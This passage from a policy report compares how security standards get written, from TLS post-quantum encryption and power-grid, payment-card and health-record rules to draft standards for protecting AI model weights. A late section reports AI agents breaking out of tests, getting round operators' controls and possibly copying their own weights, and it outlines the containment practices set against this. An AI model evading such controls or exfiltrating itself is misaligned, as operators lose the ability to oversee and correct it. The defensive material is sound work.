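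The dispute is over a separate document by Deirdre Connolly that specifies ML-KEM without the conventional part. Her IETF slides, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, present it as a simpler option for people who don't need both. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Huitema (2026) stressed that the IETF recommends a hybrid and would publish this document only for information. Dukhovni (2026) added in the same discussion that people who choose ML-KEM alone need a stable description of how to use it. The standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi had asked for such a reference. The NSA's rules for American national security systems also require ML-KEM at its highest setting.

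The main objection, which Ivezic (2026) sets out in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, is that if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM, every recorded connection that relied on it alone becomes readable at once. Tanja Lange, one of the cryptographers who tested the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG, also expected readers to take publication as an endorsement whatever the IETF's registry said. The registry would mark the method "N", meaning that the IETF takes no position on its suitability. A proposal in later IETF slides would have changed this to "D", for discouraged, grouping ML-KEM with ciphers that attackers can already break.

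Daniel Bernstein, another veteran of the Dual_EC_DRBG research, alleged government influence. On his blog, cr.yp.to (2026), he tied the proposal to the NSA's surveillance mission. Elsewhere on the blog, he accused the agency of "packing the room", citing a vote in favour from an NSA employee who had never written to the group's mailing list before. He conceded that IETF rules allow this and urged his own readers to join the list and send messages. Gutmann (2026) thought both sides had tried to stack the vote. When Jacob Appelbaum raised the NSA's history of weakening encryption on the list, Sean Turner, one of the group's chairs, ruled the exchange off-topic.

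Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, answered the charge in an online discussion, *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025). He noted that the NSA requires ML-KEM for its own top-secret information, and he saw no place in the algorithm's mathematics for a back door that only the agency could use. This is a good reply to the suspicion of a second Dual_EC_DRBG, which had an obvious place for a secret number. It doesn't address the risk of a flaw that nobody has found yet. That risk is the objectors' better argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The NSA's 2026 advisory also pointed TLS users to hybrids, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to eliminate them.

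The working group asked for final objections three times. After the first round, in December 2025, the chairs found no consensus, although the largest group wanted to publish the text unchanged. The second round, in February 2026, ended in more argument. Bernstein described it as a vote that the NSA lost, yet in *WG Last Call* (2026) he complained that in April the chairs had declared a consensus to publish. After the third round, in July, the chairs again declared rough consensus. Ivezic reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how the chairs had weighed the responses, and one of them, Joseph Salowey, declined to release further analysis.

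Ivezic, a consultant, found the decision defensible but objected that nobody could reproduce the count. The objection matters for any panel that gives experts extra weight, because whoever decides who qualifies as an expert can decide the result. A panel on AI security would do better to set those qualifications before it asks for opinions, and to publish its answer to each serious objection.

The IESG opened a final IETF-wide comment period on 30 July 2026 and planned to decide within weeks. Connolly's copy of the document was still a draft in September.

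On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the attack far short of breaking ML-KEM as used today. The panel still encouraged hybrids that combine methods from different branches of mathematics.

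That advice goes further than the hybrids the IETF has approved. A hybrid's conventional half protects users if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, as happened to SIKE, or if programmers make a mistake in the new code. It would not help against a practical quantum attack on lattices, because a quantum computer capable of that attack could almost certainly break the conventional half too. Guarding against that would take a second quantum-resistant method that doesn't use lattices. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel asked NIST to prioritise standardising more varied methods, even if they are less efficient.

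## Security rules for payment cards, power grids and health records

Protecting model weights depends more on locking doors, vetting staff, installing updates and noticing intruders than on cryptography. Several American industries have had written rules for this work for decades. Mitch and colleagues list eight such regimes and sort them by who is in charge. Federal agencies run six, covering chemical plants, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, defence suppliers, government cloud services and health records. The payment card industry runs its own, and the power industry runs its regime jointly with a federal regulator.

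Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, because too little is public about how well the firms guard themselves. Even with better data, only one of the eight regimes is run by industry, one is shared, and none is run by independent experts, so any difference in security might come from the industry being regulated rather than from who wrote the rules. Government also tends to lead where a failure could kill people or expose its own secrets, so nuclear plants would probably be better guarded than shops no matter who wrote their rules. We can still compare how each set of rules treats the firms it covers, and what happened when somebody tried to tighten it.

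### Power companies draft, a regulator sends back

Power companies share electricity with their neighbours, so one careless company can black out another's customers. After a major blackout in 1965, the industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write voluntary rules, but some companies ignored them. According to Mitch and colleagues, NERC pressed for the power to penalise these companies, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Companies that already spent money on reliability had good reason to want the others to spend money on it too.

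Under the 2005 law, NERC drafts the standards through teams that come largely from the industry, then holds a vote in which power companies have most of the voting weight. The standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, according to its *Cyber and Grid Security*. FERC can also send a standard back or order NERC to deal with a specific problem, but it can't write the new wording itself.

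NERC submitted eight cybersecurity standards in August 2006. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), known as Order 706, approved all eight and required NERC to rewrite parts of them. The country got enforceable rules without waiting for the rewrite, but those rules included the weak clauses.

Two of those clauses let companies excuse themselves. Companies were to apply all eight standards using "reasonable business judgment". NERC explained in its guidance that courts have long used this phrase to leave managers' decisions alone except in extreme cases. An auditor who found an unprotected control system might therefore have had to prove something close to bad faith or gross negligence. FERC objected that the legal test is whether managers served their own shareholders, while the 2005 law is about risks to the whole grid. This is an externality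 problem, because a company serving its shareholders can disregard the risks it creates for others.

About 70 parties had commented on the proposed order. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of power companies, said the phrase was meant to let companies decide how to comply, not whether to. Tampa Electric feared that without it companies would have to buy expensive controls that added no security. FERC answered that the standards were already so general that each company had to devise its own solutions, that companies could still consider cost, and that Tampa Electric hadn't explained how the result it feared would happen. NERC agreed to drop the phrase, and the association of rural electric cooperatives also sided with FERC, saying the phrase would in essence let companies exempt themselves.

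The other clause allowed a company to skip certain requirements, such as closing an unused network port, if it documented an "acceptance of risk". The objections here were stronger. Associations of publicly owned utilities pointed out that a badly tested software update can crash a control system, so installing it may be riskier than leaving a known flaw in place. Another commenter warned that companies would keep making such decisions but hide them.

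FERC ordered the clause removed and addressed the software problem through the standards' existing exception for measures that were not technically feasible. It widened the exception to cover measures that would be unsafe or operationally unreasonable, and told NERC to set conditions for using it. Companies would have to document and report each exception, and NERC or one of its regional bodies would have to approve it. FERC argued that although a company can accept risks to itself, someone else has to judge whether a risk is acceptable to the grid. It also warned that it would send back any replacement wording that let companies opt out in the same way.

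The two clauses don't prove capture, because the order doesn't record who proposed them or why. NERC was willing to drop them, which suggests that they may have come partly from habit, since companies had long let senior managers accept risks. But they show what an industry team may write when nobody outside the industry has read the draft.

They also qualify Dessein's finding that a veto usually makes a regulator worse off. The regulator in his model knows much less than the drafter, but FERC needed no engineering knowledge to see what "reasonable business judgment" would do. FERC itself said that the phrase raised a question of legal enforceability, not grid reliability. Removing the phrases was also fairly quick. NERC's *CS706SDT Draft Meeting Summary* (2009) records that in April 2009, fifteen months after the order, the drafting team voted 16 to 0 to adopt its replies to comments and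 start a repeat ballot on its revision. At the same meeting, the team discussed alarmed press coverage of the grid's weaknesses and a draft Senate bill, both of which may have sped up the work.

### Companies with nothing critical to protect

Scope was a harder problem. The first of the eight standards required each company to list its critical assets, using a risk assessment of its own design, and then the computer systems those assets relied on. The other seven standards depended on that list, so a company that declared no critical assets had very little left to do.

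NERC surveyed the companies about the second half of 2008, before audits began. In *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, its chief security officer, Assante (2009), reported that only 31% of separate companies had declared a critical asset and 23% had declared a critical computer system. The share with a critical asset was 29% among companies that owned or operated power stations and just under 63% among owners of transmission lines.

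The figures have at least two innocent explanations, although they look like evasion. Assante acknowledged that many of the companies are small and own nothing that matters to the wider grid. In a letter sent the same year, a member of FERC added that the survey counted a small company the same as one with many generators, so nobody could tell what share of the country's capacity the 29% owned (FERC, 2009). The member still called the matter serious.

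Assante's own explanation was that engineers design the grid to survive the sudden loss of its most important single component, and few components are critical by that test. But an intruder on a network can misuse every device in a substation at once, or do so in several substations. He thought companies had assumed that nothing was critical and then added assets one by one. He asked them to assume instead that everything was critical and then rule assets out.

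The survey therefore can't show whether these lists came from honest engineers or from managers who wanted to save money. The difference hardly matters when choosing drafters, because in either case companies that set their own scope set it narrowly. The SL5 draft has the same weakness, since it lets each organisation set the capability threshold.

NERC then replaced the methods companies had chosen for themselves with fixed tests, which it called "bright-line" criteria. NERC (2011) conceded that the survey was too coarse to show how companies had picked their assets, but said it strongly suggested that a new method was needed. One criterion covered power stations with a capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces.

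A fixed threshold stops companies from arguing that they are out of scope, but someone has to set it, and the industry's drafting team chose 1,500 megawatts. In a request for data, FERC asked NERC to explain fully how the team chose that figure, to provide the relevant meeting minutes, and to state how much of each region's capacity the threshold would cover. It also complained that for several other criteria NERC had stated what it believed the effect would be without giving an objective reason. FERC did depend on the drafters here, because a lawyer can spot an escape clause, but checking a threshold takes data on thousands of power stations that NERC and its members held.

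NERC took years to make the changes that FERC ordered in January 2008 in Order 706. According to NERC's *Consideration of Issues and Directives* (2011), the drafting team was still working through them in November 2011, and was using NIST's catalogue of controls as a reference for many of them. When FERC approved the version with fixed criteria, it gave NERC until March 31, 2013, more than five years after the order, to submit standards that fully complied with it, and required quarterly progress reports. FERC approved the next version in November 2013, and companies had to comply from July 2016.

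A later order took nearly as long to carry out. In January 2016 FERC told NERC to protect the data that control centres send one another, such as readings of how much power is flowing where. FERC approved the resulting standard, CIP-012, in January 2020, and it took effect in July 2022, six and a half years after the order. The delay mattered because an attacker who altered the readings could mislead the operators who balance the grid. CIP-012 requires each company to have a plan for reducing the risk that someone reads or alters the data in transit. Companies may use encryption, but the standard doesn't require it.

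In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the standards FERC had approved did not fully address the recommendations in NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Mitch and colleagues cite this finding as a sign that industry-led rules may be less stringent. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because NIST wrote the framework for every industry and some of its advice may matter little to a substation. GAO's other main finding was that the analysis used to decide which companies had to follow the full set of rules left out a coordinated attack on widely scattered sites. Assante had warned companies about simultaneous attacks ten years earlier.

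### Card brands write the rules for shops

Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the council that writes the payment card rules. Its Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has 12 broad requirements, with 79 more detailed ones under them, and binds everyone who handles card numbers, from corner shops to banks. A shop reports its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments, and may lose its account if it doesn't.

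Mitch and colleagues correctly class PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, as an industry-led regime, but the companies that draft it are mostly not the ones that pay for it. The card brands run the payment networks and suffer when fraud makes people distrust cards, while shops and processors buy most of the protections. The economic prediction that an industry panel will require only what its members already do therefore fits poorly here. A closer parallel in AI would be a group of large corporate customers writing security terms for the developers whose models they use. PCI DSS is detailed, as one would expect when other companies bear most of the drafters' compliance costs. A company may substitute another measure for a required one if it demonstrates that the substitute meets the same objective.

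The brands earn money when shops take cards, which gives them one strong reason to be lenient. In April 2015 the council declared that SSL and early versions of its successor, TLS, were no longer safe for card payments, and gave companies until June 2016 to stop using them. In December 2015 it moved the deadline to June 2018. The council explained that it did not want merchants to have to turn away customers with old browsers or payment terminals.

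Commercial interest clearly delayed a protection here, and the council said so openly. But the council's postponed deadline still came before March 2021, when the IETF, whose engineers had designed the protocol, formally retired TLS 1.0. The IETF had already advised against using it. An industry council may miss its own schedule and still act sooner than a voluntary body, particularly when card brands and banks can penalise companies that ignore its deadlines.

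### A strict text and a weak test

A standard can fail because it permits something dangerous or because nobody notices when firms break it, so not every breach is the drafter's fault. In 2013 thieves took the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target, which was marked as compliant with the card security standard PCI DSS at the time. The breach alone doesn't show whether the standard was too lax or the assessment was wrong.

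Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, separated the two by experiment. Shops that take cards over the internet have to pass regular scans, in which a company's software probes the website from outside. They built a fake shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the council's rules require a shop to fix 26 of those before it passes. They then ordered scans from six companies, four of which the council had approved. After each scan they fixed only what the scanner required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

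All six scanners passed the shop while it could still send passwords and other sensitive information without encryption. The best one found 21 of the 29 flaws and left 7 in the shop that it finally certified. The other three approved scanners left between 15 and 18, and the two unapproved ones left 20 and 25. Scanners missed some flaws partly because problems in a website's own code can be hard to find from outside, but they also passed the shop with flaws that they had found. All six detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, and only two refused to pass it for that reason, though the council's guideline calls for automatic failure. By the researchers' count, five of the six broke the guideline.

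Paying more did not reliably get a shop a more thorough scan. The most expensive scanner cost $2,995 a year and left 18 flaws, while one at $250 left 15. The $495 scanner gave the same result as the most expensive one because it used the same equipment. A shop chooses and pays its own scanner, and a strict one makes more work for the shop. Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, had already reported complaints that merchants looked for the cheapest and easiest certificate and that the system helped them find it.

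Rahaman and colleagues next ran gentler tests on 1,203 real shops in May 2019. They found at least one flaw that should have stopped certification on 86% of the sites. They assumed that each shop held a certificate, because banks require one, but did not confirm it. Much of the 86% comes from a single flaw. On 63% of the sites, the shop loaded program code from another company's server without checking whether anyone had tampered with it, and only one of the approved scanners had flagged this on the fake shop. Without that flaw, the researchers' counts imply that between 43% and 66% of the shops still had a disqualifying one.

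The scan also found that 62% of the shops still accepted TLS 1.0 almost a year after the postponed deadline. All four approved scanners had made the researchers switch it off on the fake shop, so the rule was clear and the scanners enforced it. Many real shops had either used a different scanner, obtained an exception, or switched TLS 1.0 back on, and their banks didn't stop them.

Six of the 35 flaws could not be detected from outside, even in principle. They included keeping full card numbers in readable form and storing the three-digit security code. Only shops with more than about a million card transactions a year may face an on-site inspection, and the rest assess themselves with a questionnaire that covers such flaws. Without an inspector, even a strict rule on how long an AI company may keep prompts would likewise depend on the company's word, because nobody can tell from outside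 whether it has deleted its logs.

### Rules that government wrote itself

The American health department wrote the 2003 security rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, without an industry ballot. Even so, the rule contains a softer version of the clauses that FERC rejected. It labels some safeguards "required" and others, including encryption, "addressable". A hospital or insurer must consider whether encrypting its records is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it decides that encryption is not, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

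The department had an argument for this, since HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, from hospital chains to single doctors, and in 2003 encryption was expensive and awkward for a small practice. But the clause leaves the judgement to the organisation that would pay for the encryption, and no outsider has to approve it beforehand. In January 2025, more than twenty years later, the department proposed to abolish the distinction and require organisations to encrypt health data in storage and in transit, with limited exceptions. Many security engineers would regard such encryption as basic practice. The proposal was still pending at the end of 2025, and the 2003 wording remained in force.

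Compliance checks under HIPAA have also been thin. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. In the early years the department relied mainly on organisations' assessments of themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. A flexible rule gives very little help to small providers, which told auditors that they struggled even to complete the risk assessment because no one on staff knew how.

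In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security's programme for high-risk chemical plants, called CFATS, set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems. Each plant proposed how to meet them, and officials reviewed its plan and could demand changes. CFATS therefore left plants at least as much freedom as HIPAA leaves hospitals, but officials had to approve how they used it. The department applied the rules only to plants that held dangerous quantities of certain chemicals, which avoided the problem NERC had with companies choosing their own scope.

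The programme had two weaknesses that industry drafters did not cause. Its cybersecurity guidance went unrevised for more than a decade. Then in 2023 Congress let the underlying law expire, and the department lost its power to enforce any of the standards. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a site the programme covered. An AI security law with an expiry date could also lapse without anyone deciding that it was a bad law.

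### How much depends on the drafter

| Regime | Who writes the text | Who decides on exceptions | How fast the text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Industry teams, subject to FERC's approval | At first the company, later NERC or a regional body | Full response to a 2008 order due in 2013 |
| Payment cards | A council that the card brands founded | The company must demonstrate an equal alternative | Regular new versions, with one deadline put back two years |
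| Health records | The health department | The hospital or insurer, in writing | Encryption clause unchanged from 2003 to at least 2025 |
| Chemical plants | The homeland security department | Officials who reviewed each site's plan | Cybersecurity guidance unrevised for over a decade |

How much discretion a security standard gives firms probably depends more on how similar the firms are than on who wrote it. Power companies and the health department both wrote texts that let firms judge their own exceptions, while private card brands wrote the most prescriptive of the four texts. Every shop handles the same kind of card number in roughly the same way, whereas power stations and hospitals vary a great deal. The few companies that train the largest AI models use similar chips in similar data centres, so detailed rules for guarding weights should be easier to write than they were for hospitals.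 Rules for inference data would have to fit many more kinds of business.

The motive behind an exemption seems to vary with the drafter. The power industry's wording protected companies from second-guessing by a regulator, the card council's delay protected sales, and the health department was trying not to overwhelm small practices. Users' data is left unencrypted in each case, but the remedies differ. A regulator can strike out an industry's exemption in one order, as FERC did, while a government worried about small firms has to find them money or technical help before it can ask for more.

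The payment card standard changed more often than either government text, contrary to the common view that committees of companies are slower. The revision history in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2016) lists new versions in October 2008 and July 2009, and the document is itself version 3.2. NERC had the slowest industry process, and its drafters needed both their members' votes and a regulator's approval. This gives some support to the idea that each extra approval adds time, although the power standards also required changes to equipment that companies expected to keep for decades. Frequent revision doesn't prove that a standard is strict, because a council can also revise the rules in its own favour.

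Checks on compliance were weak whichever kind of body wrote the rules. The Department of Defense wrote tough rules for its suppliers but at first took their word that they complied. Audits in 2019 found contractors that lacked basic protections such as a second login step, and the department now requires many suppliers to hire outside assessors. Outside assessors do not guarantee good checking, as the case of the card scanners shows, and they can become a bottleneck. When the government's programme for approving cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services.

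These regimes therefore offer less support for choosing any particular drafter than for keeping three decisions away from the firm that would save money on them: whether the rules cover it, whether it may skip a control, and who inspects it. An industry panel can write standards that respect those limits, as NERC's did after 2008. Mitch and colleagues rate an industry-run scheme for AI below a government-run one on security, but there is so little data on outcomes that the rating is a judgement about incentives. The power industry's history suggests that the security of an industry-run scheme would depend a good deal on whether someone could send the panel's draft back.

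## The first standards for protecting model weights

AI developers don't yet have a binding security standard like those for power grids or payment cards. Since 2024, however, several groups have written voluntary documents on protecting model weights. The drafters include a research institute, a non-profit task force, government agencies, independent experts working for the EU, and the companies themselves. The documents cover similar topics, so one can compare them to see whether the wording reflects the drafters' interests.

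### RAND's scale

Several later texts borrow their security levels from RAND's 2024 report. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study, and its funding statement names no donors. Five of the six authors worked at RAND and the sixth at Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 were senior staff at AI companies and four had previously worked at such companies, so more than half had at some point worked for the kind of firm the levels describe. The rest were six national security officials, six specialists from the wider security industry and two experts on insider threats.

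RAND decided which security level each protection belonged to using experts' scores, from 1 to 5, for how feasible each way of stealing weights would be for each class of attacker. The experts assumed that the victim was an ordinary technology company. RAND placed each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Suppose that criminal syndicates score 1 for picking up radio signals that leak from a computer, and leading state-backed groups score 3. Shielding against such signals is then first required at SL4. If the syndicates' score rose to 2, every developer aiming at SL3 would need it too.

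One point on a five-point scale can therefore move a large cost from one level to the next. Eight of the 38 attacks were out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. RAND published a rough average of the scores, which does not show whether company staff rated attacks as less feasible than officials did. To guard against wishful answers, it threw out any score that contradicted a known attack. It also adjusted the levels after further rounds with the experts, so the final lists depend partly on judgement that readers cannot retrace.

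RAND had a good argument for defining fixed security levels. Most general security frameworks now let each organisation work out its own needs, which is sensible when a failure mainly hurts that organisation. But if a stolen model is dangerous, one security team's unusual view of the threat can put everyone at risk. The 2024 report still lets each developer choose its own level and adapt the measures. In July 2026 RAND applied the same method to research know-how, listing 44 ways to steal it and defining five more levels. RAND called this newer framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", whereas it had placed its 2024 levels closer to the prescriptive end.

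### Who wrote the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force was the first group to turn part of RAND's scale into a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project inside a charity, led by Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. Neither this description nor the standard names the project's funders.

A core staff of six signed the standard. Engineers from AI companies, government and data centres helped to develop and test the controls, and a separate group of senior people from the same fields gave strategic direction. The 19 people thanked by name include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Four of them work at Anthropic and two at Irregular. The list also includes the heads of ZeroRISC and Tinfoil, whose products are built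 on secure hardware. The draft would make developers buy more of this hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse the whole text.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) discussed what the companies would accept. She thought American security clearances were too slow for the AI industry, said that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and doubted that engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. She advised outsiders to work on what the companies' security leads say they need. The draft follows some of this advice by replacing government clearances with a private vetting scheme and allowing the protected network to reach offices in San Francisco, provided that those offices meet the same physical rules as the data centre.

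This is industry influence, but the reasons are public and hard to dismiss, since a standard that drove away the engineers would protect very little. The draft also goes well beyond what companies already do. Thiergart estimated in the same talk that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. The draft is meant to defend against far more capable attackers than those levels cover, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion and the help of a state.

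### How the design works

Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls as an overlay on NIST's catalogue. Almost all concern things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because the task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its main example is a company whose AI does most of the company's research. Such a company earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the drafters could write controls that cut the model off from the internet altogether.

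The design has two boundaries. The outer one surrounds a network with no outside connections, where staff work and AI systems run experiments. Inside it are weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and every machine that has to read them. Each enclave occupies a single building. Every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs in an enclave, so nobody may type and run code freely there. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave, on a confined machine with few privileges.

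The model's answers still have to leave the enclave, so the draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can flow out. This works because the weights are far larger than the answers. Two terabytes of weights would cross an ordinary ten-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 185 days, even if nobody noticed it. That rate still allows roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a thousand researchers to each receive 30 tokens a second.

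A thief could copy the weights faster by compressing them first. Engineers routinely store weights with fewer bits per number, and going from 16 bits to 4 would cut the 185 days to 46, though it would somewhat reduce the model's quality. But the thief would also have to share the connection with legitimate traffic. With only a tenth of the capacity, the compressed copy would take about 15 months, and the thief would then have to get it across the outer boundary. The limit does little to protect anything small, such as a training method that fits on one page. It would also leave too little capacity for a public chatbot with millions of users. In her talk, Thiergart left open whether a company could serve customers at SL5 at all.

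The draft gives no number for the limit on how fast data can leave. Each company sets its own, based on the size of its model and its view of the threat. The draft also suggests ways to save capacity, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. A company in a hurry could satisfy the wording with a loose limit. Publishing the calculation would be a simple remedy, because anyone could divide the model's size by the permitted speed to see how long copying the weights would take.

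Traffic between buildings on the outer network passes through two encryption devices made by different companies. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so a spy who finds a flaw in one product, or has bribed its maker, must still get past the other. The draft calls this the "Rule of Two", after an NSA programme that protects classified information with commercial products. The protection fails if both devices have the same weakness, which can happen when two manufacturers buy the same chip or use the same software library. The draft defines different suppliers only as different manufacturers or companies.

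The remaining gap is inside the data centre. A large model runs on many chips, which pass partial results and sometimes weights to one another over short, very fast links. Someone who taps a link can read this data. The draft would have each chip prove its identity to its neighbours and encrypt what it sends, without relying on the host computer that manages the chips. The chip must also block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring that access.

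Chips on sale when the draft appeared could not do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues say that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the host's processor, and that chipmakers' threat models leave out physical attacks. A compromised host might also run several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, even though each is harmless alone. The draft suggests that developers could prevent this with firmware that enforces an approved sequence, or with a few large operations that somebody has checked as a whole. Neither has yet been shown to work for everything developers do, and the draft lists this as an open question.

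### Who inspects the building

The draft's physical rules come from the American government's standard for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. They forbid wireless devices, and also windows where safety codes allow. Entrances must have double doors that admit one person at a time. Racks in the enclaves need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A government official inspects and accredits the intelligence rooms, but under the draft the company's chief security officer or site manager does this.

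The drafters ask whether self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance", and the history of payment cards suggests that it may not. A security officer who fails a new data centre could delay a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and would have to explain the delay to the executives who set the officer's pay. But the drafters may have had no better inspector to name, because a private company can't normally get this accreditation unless it does classified work for an agency that sponsors the room.

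The other unresolved choice is the grade of encryption. The draft requires devices that have passed FIPS 140-3 at Level 3 or above. FIPS 140-3, a government standard for encryption equipment, has four levels, and Level 3 adds defences against people who open the device. The NSA also certifies "Type 1" devices, which protect the government's own secrets, but only agencies and their contractors can normally buy them. The drafters say Type 1 may be preferable if the government will cooperate.

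Using two commercial encryption devices in series is a respectable option, since the NSA accepts a similar arrangement for some classified data. But the draft is meant to stop attackers who know things about encryption that the public doesn't. A commercial laboratory can't test devices against methods it doesn't know about, though the NSA might be able to. A company that bought NSA-certified Type 1 devices would then depend on an agency whose designs outsiders can't examine. For model weights, at least, the agency and an American developer share an interest in protecting them.

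The drafters also doubt that private employers can vet staff well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. Employers can't search intelligence files, and some American states restrict how they may monitor their workers. The drafters propose five grades of sensitivity and a long disclosure form modelled on the government's. Staff in the highest grade would undergo new checks every 13 months and those in the lowest every 18, with much closer monitoring between checks for the highest grade.

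*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the latest update to June 4, 2026, and invites readers to comment on any control through a form on that control's page. The list in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* is unchanged from the March version. Three months is a short time to settle arguments about espionage and encryption, but the questions still open are the ones that involve the largest costs. Once someone answers them, the task force could help outsiders by publishing the comments it received and who sent them.

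### NIST's overlays for AI developers

NIST is the obvious neutral drafter in the United States, and it began work on AI overlays in August 2025. Anyone may join the discussion on Slack or email comments. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned parts: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. The last is the most relevant to model weights. The project got its present name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST did not change the documents it had already issued.

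Progress has been slow. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the part on predictive AI, which covers systems that sort job applicants or assess loans. That was still the only outline on the project page in October 2026. For the part on developers, NIST planned a table linking its catalogue to two earlier documents on AI development, "resources pending". More than a year after the project began, NIST was thus still waiting for staff or money to produce a weights standard, whereas the SL5 task force published 43 controls within a year of its founding.

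The outline assumes that an organisation already meets NIST's moderate baseline, the middle of three sets of controls, although NIST (2026) asked for other suggestions. That baseline seems reasonable for software that sorts job applications, but it would be low for the weights of a leading model. The SL5 drafters plan to build on the American military's rules for secret information instead. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST presents them as a starting point for organisations that use or develop AI.

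NIST's open process has an advantage over a closed panel because critics can join the discussion without an invitation, but it still favours companies that can spare an engineer to follow it. NIST also says that the overlays should protect "information and users", which is a broader aim than the SL5 draft's. There is no text yet for the developers' part, so it is too early to judge whether that part will keep the broader aim.

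### When the thief is the model

The government moved faster on accidents during the training and testing of AI agents. On October 16, 2026, NIST's AI centre CAISSI, the NSA, and CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, published ten practices for such accidents. Several leading developers had disclosed in the previous months that agents had broken out of their tests. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies defined a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets round its operator's controls.

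Such an agent may copy its own weights somewhere its operator can't reach. The agencies tell operators to watch for this in particular, and for anyone running a model without monitoring. They recommend giving agents as little access as possible, discarding machines after each use, and blocking every network address that is not on a short list. Operators should assume the agent will find any hole they leave. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also advises operators to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, and to test their controls before relying on them.

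Some of these measures would also slow a human spy, so a company could pay for both defences at once. The SL5 draft also notes this overlap, but leaves most of the problem of disloyal models to a later version.

Under the voluntary practices, companies should bring in outside auditors, but their own senior leaders make the main decision, which is whether the risk is low enough to start or resume a run. The practices also encourage companies to tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses, and to inform the public as early as feasible, but they set no deadline. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga wrote in a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that OpenAI had notified Australia 84 days after one breach.

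The same article points out that about half of roughly 30 disclosed incidents affected an outside party, while the practices are mainly for companies that train or test agents. It also objects that an agent misled by an outsider's hidden instructions doesn't count as a control incident. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because ordinary rules on cybersecurity incidents already cover attacks by outsiders. Mitiga has a financial interest here, since it sells help with such incidents to companies that might become victims.

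Developers helped shape the text, so its focus on them is unsurprising. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of Task Group 8 in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST meant this group for organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies had also consulted more widely, through an earlier workshop on AI incidents with over 400 people from industry, universities, government and civil society.

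But the focus may come from the assignment, because the agencies set out to write about training and testing, which happen inside AI companies. Outsiders know who commented but not which sentences changed, and a version from before the feedback would largely settle whether the comments shaped the focus.

### Europe drops a number

Europe offers a better chance to compare drafts. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. To spell this out, the European Commission organised the drafting of a Code of Practice, led by 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against risk. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code came out on July 10, 2025. Signing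 is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

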